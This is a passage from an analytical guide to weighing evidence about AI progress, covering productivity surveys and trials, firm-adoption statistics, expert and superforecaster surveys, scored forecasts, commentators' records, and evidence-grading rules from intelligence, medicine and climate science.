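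Answers about speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour. Without AI it would have taken a week, and she wouldn't have thought it worth the time. She did the task many times faster, but gained much less than that speedup suggests. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI speeds up research should therefore prefer the question about value, although people find it harder to answer.

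METR has several reasons to suspect that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, whereas the first trial, which studied different people, was measuring a slowdown at that time.

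A survey of US firms in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives also perceived larger gains in general productivity than were measured. In the consultancy McKinsey's latest survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, but most firms had not yet turned this into earnings growth, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026).

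In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about the previous three years. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm. This need not contradict workers' reports of big gains. If a tenth of a firm's staff become 20% more productive, the firm as a whole gains 2%, which an executive could easily miss.

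Forecasters can reasonably assume that people overstate how much faster AI makes them, but they should not subtract 40 points from every new survey. Nobody has measured how large the error is with current tools, and questions about speed, value and company performance probably need different corrections.

### More code, fewer releases

Work records avoid errors of memory, but they may measure the wrong thing. In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that have been made part of the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times.

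AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Averaged over all the months since each developer started, the gain was between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method. The lower estimates may be too low because they exclude much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 as a general trend unrelated to AI.

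The extra requests seem to contain real work. Their median size grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had merely split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the number of reviewers grew much less than the number of requests. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

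The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands. The company also had no limit on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for other firms. The estimated gain was 44% in code repositories created in 2022 or later but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. METR's 2025 trial also used mature projects, so the slowdown it found may partly reflect the age of the code.

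A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured software releases as well as coding activity. It used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% once they also added agents that work alone. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and software releases rose by only 30%.

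Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the drop. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since those agents can't release software directly. For the tools that both figures cover, the comparison is 140% more commits with 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production, with equal weight on each input, this gives

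output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the estimate holds for future tools, forecasters should expect much larger output gains from AI that can take over reviewing and testing than from AI that only writes code faster.

Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had mostly increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so AI may have produced gains there that the study could not detect.

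### How many firms use AI?

Surveys disagree even about how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses, a new group every two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives the share using AI in July 2026 as 22%, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts it at 24.6% by early October.

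McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 44% of organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise. This is much higher than the Census Bureau's figure, even though the Census Bureau counts any use of AI. Part of the difference is that large companies make up more of McKinsey's sample. Of its 1,630 respondents, 595 worked at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, while fewer than one in a hundred US firms has 250 or more employees.

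Whether a survey counts firms or workers can matter just as much. If a town has 99 firms of five people each and one firm of 495, and only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of the town's firms have adopted it, but 50% of its workers are at a firm that has. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work. A survey of executives, weighted by employment, found that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI.

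Allen attributes most of the spread to differences in who is asked and what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census survey's answers by employment, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the unweighted Census figure and the executives' 78%.

| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Share |
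|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Allen | December 2025 | Firms | 18% |
| Census survey, from Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Household survey, from Allen | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of executives, from Allen | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% |

The household survey suggests that the Census figure is too low as a measure of whether firms use AI at all. If 41% of workers use AI in their jobs, at least 41% must work at firms where somebody uses it, but the weighted Census figure is only 32%. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but people answering for their firm may also ignore casual use or not know about it. About one in ten Census respondents answers "do not know". Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to say their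 company uses AI.

Adoption figures are also a poor guide to how much people use AI. In the household survey, 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week, less than a third of those who used it at all. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### What one change of wording did

Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions". According to the think tank EIG, the share of firms answering yes was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. By December it was 18%.

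Almost all of that jump came from the change in the question's wording. A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption rise by more than seven points in two months, compared with 3.9 points in a year under the old wording. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not correct the series, because the effect varied by industry. Allen reports that the new wording raised the figure by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an unnamed Census economist opposed the change because it broke the trend.

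St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that survey wording explains most of the apparent gap between workers' use of AI and their employers'. Several early papers had wrongly concluded from the narrow question's low figures that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and asked why workers were so far ahead. In Europe, where a survey asks about both kinds of use, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production.

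However, the European pattern overestimated the size of the effect. Applied to the US figure for early 2025, it predicted that 34% of firms used AI for any purpose, twice the share measured with the new question. The European survey names eight technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

The change in the survey question also makes it hard to say whether adoption is speeding up. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points (68%) in a year under the old question and by 7.3 points (42%) in eleven months under the new one. Forecasters can trust that adoption rose in both periods, but they should fit a growth rate to only one series at a time.

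Small movements in one series can also mislead. In the title of a September 2025 chart of Census data, the investment firm Apollo said that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later and found that, on the new question, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The new data can't show whether the earlier dip was real, but adoption at large firms has risen steadily since the question changed.

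### The 86% of small businesses

The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) is a news agency report from October 2026 on a Goldman Sachs survey. All 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's own training programme for small businesses. Owners who join such a programme are probably more ambitious than most and better informed about new tools. Many readers see only the headline and miss the statement in the article's last lines that the findings do not describe all US small businesses.

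Census data show much lower adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, under 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI in May. The programme's alumni may run larger firms than that, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Goldman's figures are more useful for showing the trend within one group, where adoption rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% and then 86%.

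Survey results differ even more on jobs. In the same survey, 5% of the owners who used AI said they had added positions because of it, and 6% said they had cut staff. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 47% said AI was creating jobs and 6% said it was allowing them to reduce staff. Respondents could agree that AI creates jobs without having hired anybody, so the Chamber's 47% may measure opinion more than hiring. A forecaster of employment should use questions about what firms did and check the answers against payroll data.

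### What to ask people and what to measure

Surveys of firms' short-term plans have predicted their use of AI well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that. Around the start of 2026, the expected share was 22%, and the Bureau found in July that 22% of firms were using AI. Two accurate predictions don't guarantee that the next will be accurate, but forecasters have almost no other way to get this information.

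Surveys also let people explain their reasons. The New York Fed found in August 2026 that firms without AI cited cost least often as a reason for not using it, while more than a third worried about privacy or security. If those answers are accurate, cheaper models alone will not persuade many of these firms to adopt AI.

Expectations about several years ahead deserve less weight. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives decide whom to hire, so their answers are better evidence of current plans, but neither group has a track record on such forecasts.

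Only a comparison with people or periods without AI can show how much it changes output. Trials provide the cleanest comparison, although METR's second trial shows how quickly a tool's popularity can make them impractical. Usage logs cover far more people, but heavy users differ from light ones, and activity is easier to count than value. Forecasters still need official statistics for total economic output.

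METR has suggested a way to make surveys more like trials. The median respondent in its 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR distrusts such answers, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit. It proposes asking again, but with some chance that respondents will actually lose their AI tools for a month.

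## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and opinion pieces

Firms can predict fairly accurately whether they will be using AI in six months, because the decision is largely theirs. Nobody can know as much about what AI will be able to do in 2040, so forecasters often rely on the opinions of AI researchers. The longest-running series of surveys of these researchers is by the research project AI Impacts, which has conducted four since 2016.

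*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, which drew 2,778 replies from people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do various tasks and when they could do all human work. Each respondent gave three points, such as the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached 50%. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the survey would report 2047, even though no respondent gave a 50% chance by that year.

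### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks survey respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, it tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

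| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Second wait ÷ first wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a wait of 122 years.

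Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question explicitly excluded adoption. Sarma and colleagues misread the question in this way, describing the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

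The two questions produce different dates, but the expected wait has shrunk at a similar rate for both. It fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, and by a fifth to a quarter between 2023 and 2024. A forecaster can therefore learn more from changes in the answer to one question than from the date itself. But a change may partly reflect respondents' mood at the time. The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

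Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a date or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how likely each milestone was by a fixed year, and the other half estimated when it would reach a fixed probability. For every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years and the second group's implied 17. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives the two equal weight.

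Answers to questions about catastrophe may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by its lead researcher Katja Grace, discusses an earlier experiment by other researchers. Participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were almost a million times lower than those from the usual question. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that the lower estimates are not necessarily better.

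### Answers that waited 21 months

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents had not seen DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier in the previous round and another five years earlier, to 2042, in this one. Researchers would probably give an even earlier date now, but the survey doesn't measure how much earlier.

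Survey results are often published long after the answers were collected. The preprint of the 2023 round appeared within about three months, but the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, took two years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported answers from late 2019, when researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Grace writes in the FAQ that publication is slow and that survey results are much more interesting when fresh.

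Faster surveys are often smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and the results were out within about a month. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, under a definition that requires the abilities of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In a sample this small, chance alone could move that figure by about eight percentage points either way. That error is small compared with the effects of question wording, so if the respondents are typical, the quick survey may be the better guide to roughly what researchers currently think.

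### Who answers

The larger surveys have a similar problem, because most researchers don't reply. AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of the latest respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

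AI Impacts has tried to narrow that range. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to answer, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole group, 5%. This is good evidence that a few worried activists did not produce the 2023 result.

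Other gaps in the sample may make the timelines too long. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its list of names.

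Surveys that recruit from one community can be much less representative. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences and found that the choice of conference significantly affected every forecast. Attendees of the one on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more confident in them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) similarly notes that 72 of the 170 respondents to an influential earlier survey came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the field's most cited authors.

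Some panels select for a point of view by design. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ranks AI dangers, 269 of the 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. They are well qualified to compare risks, but their level of concern is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think, since people who think the risks are small seldom spend years studying them.

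A person's employer may also affect their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in the summer of 2025. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could bring about explosive growth by improving itself. Interviews can't show whether they differ because company researchers see newer models or because company researchers have more at stake.

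### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

A survey shows what experts believe, but forecasters can only judge the experts' accuracy once the outcomes are known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament to collect forecasts that can be checked in this way. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters tried to persuade one another and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October.

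Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly beaten their peers at predicting events. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the volunteers in such contests. Organisers usually rank people by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the person gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The questions in these contests are unusually clear, so skill at answering them may not carry over to vaguer ones.

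By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall. They differed on AI. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the experts had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

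Those figures do not prove that either group underestimated AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 40 milestones and four of them happen. Her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but her average probability for the milestones that happened is only 10%. Averaging over only the milestones that happened also favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A fair test must include milestones that people expected but that did not happen.

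Other evidence does suggest a real bias. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. The superforecasters made this mistake despite their good general forecasting records, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict how AI would develop in 2025. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people took part. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all participants thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, 12 years sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected at about the same time.

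Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Known at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
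| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and clearly too low on two others. Many forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions had not extended the existing trend. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

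The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the miss. OpenAI's later audit found that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem but failed those tests would score about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Before the audit, Epoch had estimated the error rate at 5–10% and doubted that it explained the miss.

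An outdated starting figure caused part of the error on revenue. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the December total would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, reaching about 4.8 times the December total in one year.

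The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But there were only three questions, and OpenAI decided the answers itself, so a forecaster could have been right about what the models could do and still wrong about how cautiously OpenAI would rate them.

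### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. In April 2026 it asked about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
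|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to at least double by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of about four hours, which meant the median forecasts for the whole year were too low within three weeks. In 2022, superforecasters had given AI progress much lower odds than the experts did, but they now expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than the experts.

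A median does not show how widely experts on the same panel disagree. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the panel's first results, including the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and the least confident quarter at 30%.

His summary also repeats a mistake that the institute later corrected. It says that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25%. So would an expert who saw a one-in-four chance of progress so fast that nobody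 could deny it. The figure therefore can't be used directly as a probability of rapid progress.

### Which way the errors run

Since 2021, people have more often underestimated than overestimated how fast AI's measured abilities would grow. The largest miss may turn out to be the mathematics forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Specialists still have to review them, but 22 years already looks much too long.

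The bias varies by benchmark. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly too low on two of those four. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five would be too low about 20% of the time. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, because a better model improves many of them at once. Twenty low forecasts from a single year of unusually fast progress are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a few low forecasts from each of several years.

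Forecasts of AI's effects have been wrong in both directions. The AI Digest forecasters expected barely half of the companies' actual revenue. They also expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to be more than three times what it was. Dario Amodei's predicted date for AI-written code was too early, even for his own company. But firms predicted their own use of AI accurately.

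Forecasters can predict a benchmark score by extending the series of published scores. AI's effects, such as those on productivity and jobs, depend on customers, regulators and public opinion, for which forecasters have less data. A reader might reasonably raise an expert panel's one-year forecast for a benchmark, but the record of past forecasts gives no reason to raise its forecast for productivity or jobs in the same way.

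### What Tetlock found about commentators

Most opinion about AI appears in essays and interviews whose predictions nobody scores for accuracy. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the more famous experts tended to be less accurate.

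Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, so his results can't show that AI researchers are as bad at forecasting AI. Predicting a benchmark score six months ahead is a narrower task than predicting the fate of a government, and benchmark scores follow a steadier trend. His results also don't mean that people without expertise forecast better. Of the three groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public gave the lowest year-end forecast for the time horizon, which was therefore the furthest from what METR measured in May.

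His point about simple rules does seem to apply to AI. Extending the trend would have improved many of the Cybench forecasts, and the forecasters who ignored it mostly argued that the test was hard. When a commentator predicts that a trend will soon break, a forecaster should look for a specific reason and give the claim little weight if there isn't one.

### Who keeps the score

Commentators' predictions are most useful when someone else has graded them, but that is hard to arrange. The AI Digest survey partly tests the view behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and its abilities then surge. Epoch wrote its review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Their involvement matters little for the results, because anyone can check the benchmark scores. It may matter more for the choice of questions, about half of which concerned benchmarks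 related to AI research. Believers in the scenario think those benchmarks are important, while a sceptic might have asked about profits or unemployment.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group was hardly sceptical, since 90% of all participants expected such machines by 2040. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about the accuracy of critics such as Gary Marcus, who doubt that current methods will produce such machines at all.

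Sceptics' forecasts are also hard to score because a correct one is often only weak evidence that the sceptic understands AI better. Suppose a sceptic says each January that there is a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and an enthusiast says 90%. Each year without AGI favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After five such years the ratio is about 1.6, although the sceptic can claim five correct predictions in a row. If AGI arrives, that year favours the enthusiast by 10 to 1. To learn which of them understands AI better, a forecaster needs questions that they disagree on strongly and that will be settled soon, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue next year.

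When commentators grade their own predictions, they choose which ones to count and how to interpret vague ones. The dispute over what Amodei meant by "90 percent of the code" shows how much interpretation can matter. Readers can reduce the problem by recording each prediction when it appears, along with what would count as a miss.

### What to take from an essay

An opinion piece can offer new facts and an argument that readers can check, and a forecaster can use both even if the author is biased or unknown. Readers may also trust the author's judgement because of their reputation or experience. That trust matters most when nobody can check the claim, but poor judgement is also least likely to be found out in those cases.

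Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects fast progress in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within three years after AGI arrives.

The essay's most useful factual claim is that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage. Readers can check this against company accounts instead of relying on Alexander's opinion. If true, it supports his view that AI will spread faster than the PC, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. But revenue is an imperfect measure of how widely AI is used, because a few heavy users can account for much of it.

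On AGI, Alexander argues that models are already clever enough for most such jobs and mainly lack the ability to work for long periods without getting confused. METR's time horizons suggest to him that they will gain this ability around the early end of his range. A forecaster who accepts this argument relies on METR's measurements, which are unreliable for the longest tasks. Alexander also says what could prove him wrong, including a shortage of computing power around 2028 and a lack of lasting memory in AI systems, and a forecaster can watch for both.

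AI could be doing half of all knowledge work by 2030 if AGI arrives by 2027 and spreads within three years. His separate probabilities put the chance of this at 25% of 25%, or about 6%, if the two steps are independent. Other routes, such as AGI in 2028 and a faster spread, would add to that. Quoting his 25% for AGI by 2027 as a forecast of mass job losses by that date would badly misrepresent him.

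Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI experts don't have one. He cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more.

His figures are consistent with Portfolio, which reports a median of 10% from the same AI Impacts survey, with 26% of researchers giving at least 25%. His conclusion is harder to accept in full. Such wide disagreement does mean that most individual researchers must be far from the truth, as Grace also says. But their average may still be informative unless they share a bias. Their answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that they might.

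The disagreement may also matter less for a decision than for a forecast. A reader commenting on the essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. A forecaster can use that argument without knowing who wrote it, because it depends only on how bad extinction would be.

### Who gets heard

Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored Hanania's essay. Ege Erdil, one of the company's founders, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. Hanania disclosed the sponsorship, and there is no sign that it affected his argument, which readers can check against the survey. The sponsorship would be a stronger reason for caution if the essay had relied on private information.

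Publication also selects for confidence and luck. Suppose 100 commentators each make a bold prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true. About five will be right by chance, and editors and podcast hosts are likely to invite those five back. Readers then see their impressive records but never learn about the 95 who were wrong. A commentator's famous success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless readers can also see the rest of the predictions.

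A contest that ranks everyone who entered avoids part of this problem. In the AI Digest survey, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. If the ranking were pure luck, a person chosen in advance would finish in the top 14 about one time in 30. Epoch named these two after seeing the results, so their ranks are weaker evidence of skill than those odds suggest, but they are still better evidence than a reputation based on a single good call.

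## Combining the sources in one forecast

A forecaster who knows how each kind of source tends to err still has to combine several sources into one number. People in intelligence, medicine, climate science and engineering have written rules for this, and each set of rules has failed in ways that matter for AI.

### Rules from other fields

Military intelligence officers grade reports with the Admiralty code, which began in the British navy and is now common across NATO. They give the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they can't judge it. They separately give the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they can't judge it. A doubtful report from a usually reliable source is graded B4. Separate grades are useful for judging AI companies' claims, because a reproducible benchmark score and a chief executive's forecast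 deserve different numbers even when they come from the same company.

Officers find it hard to assign the two grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied US Army intelligence reports in 1968 and found that the letter and the number mostly matched, as in A1 or B2, so the second grade added little. Samet (1975) asked army officers what probability each grade stood for and got widely different answers. The code also doesn't grade how old the information is, and a 1, which means other sources confirm the claim, adds little if those sources all repeat the same announcement.

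Doctors who write treatment guidelines use GRADE, which sorts evidence into high, moderate, low and very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for risk of bias, conflicting results, too few data, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in question. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

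Under GRADE, model age counts as indirectness. The trial of AI help for biology beginners would start at high, then lose one level because people now use other models and another because so few participants finished. But a lower grade only expresses less certainty, whereas a forecaster usually knows which way an old AI result has moved. GRADE's starting point also fits AI badly, because a benchmark run can be a good measurement of what a model does even though it has no control group. Even in medicine, Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) found that the grades were only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimates would hold up as new studies appeared.

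The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) prefers peer-reviewed work but lets its authors use other literature if they assess its quality. In 2007 it stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The chapter's writers had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's remarks. The IPCC's rules already required a critical assessment of such sources. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the writers did not follow up, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated. It later tightened the rules and excluded blogs, social media and broadcasts.

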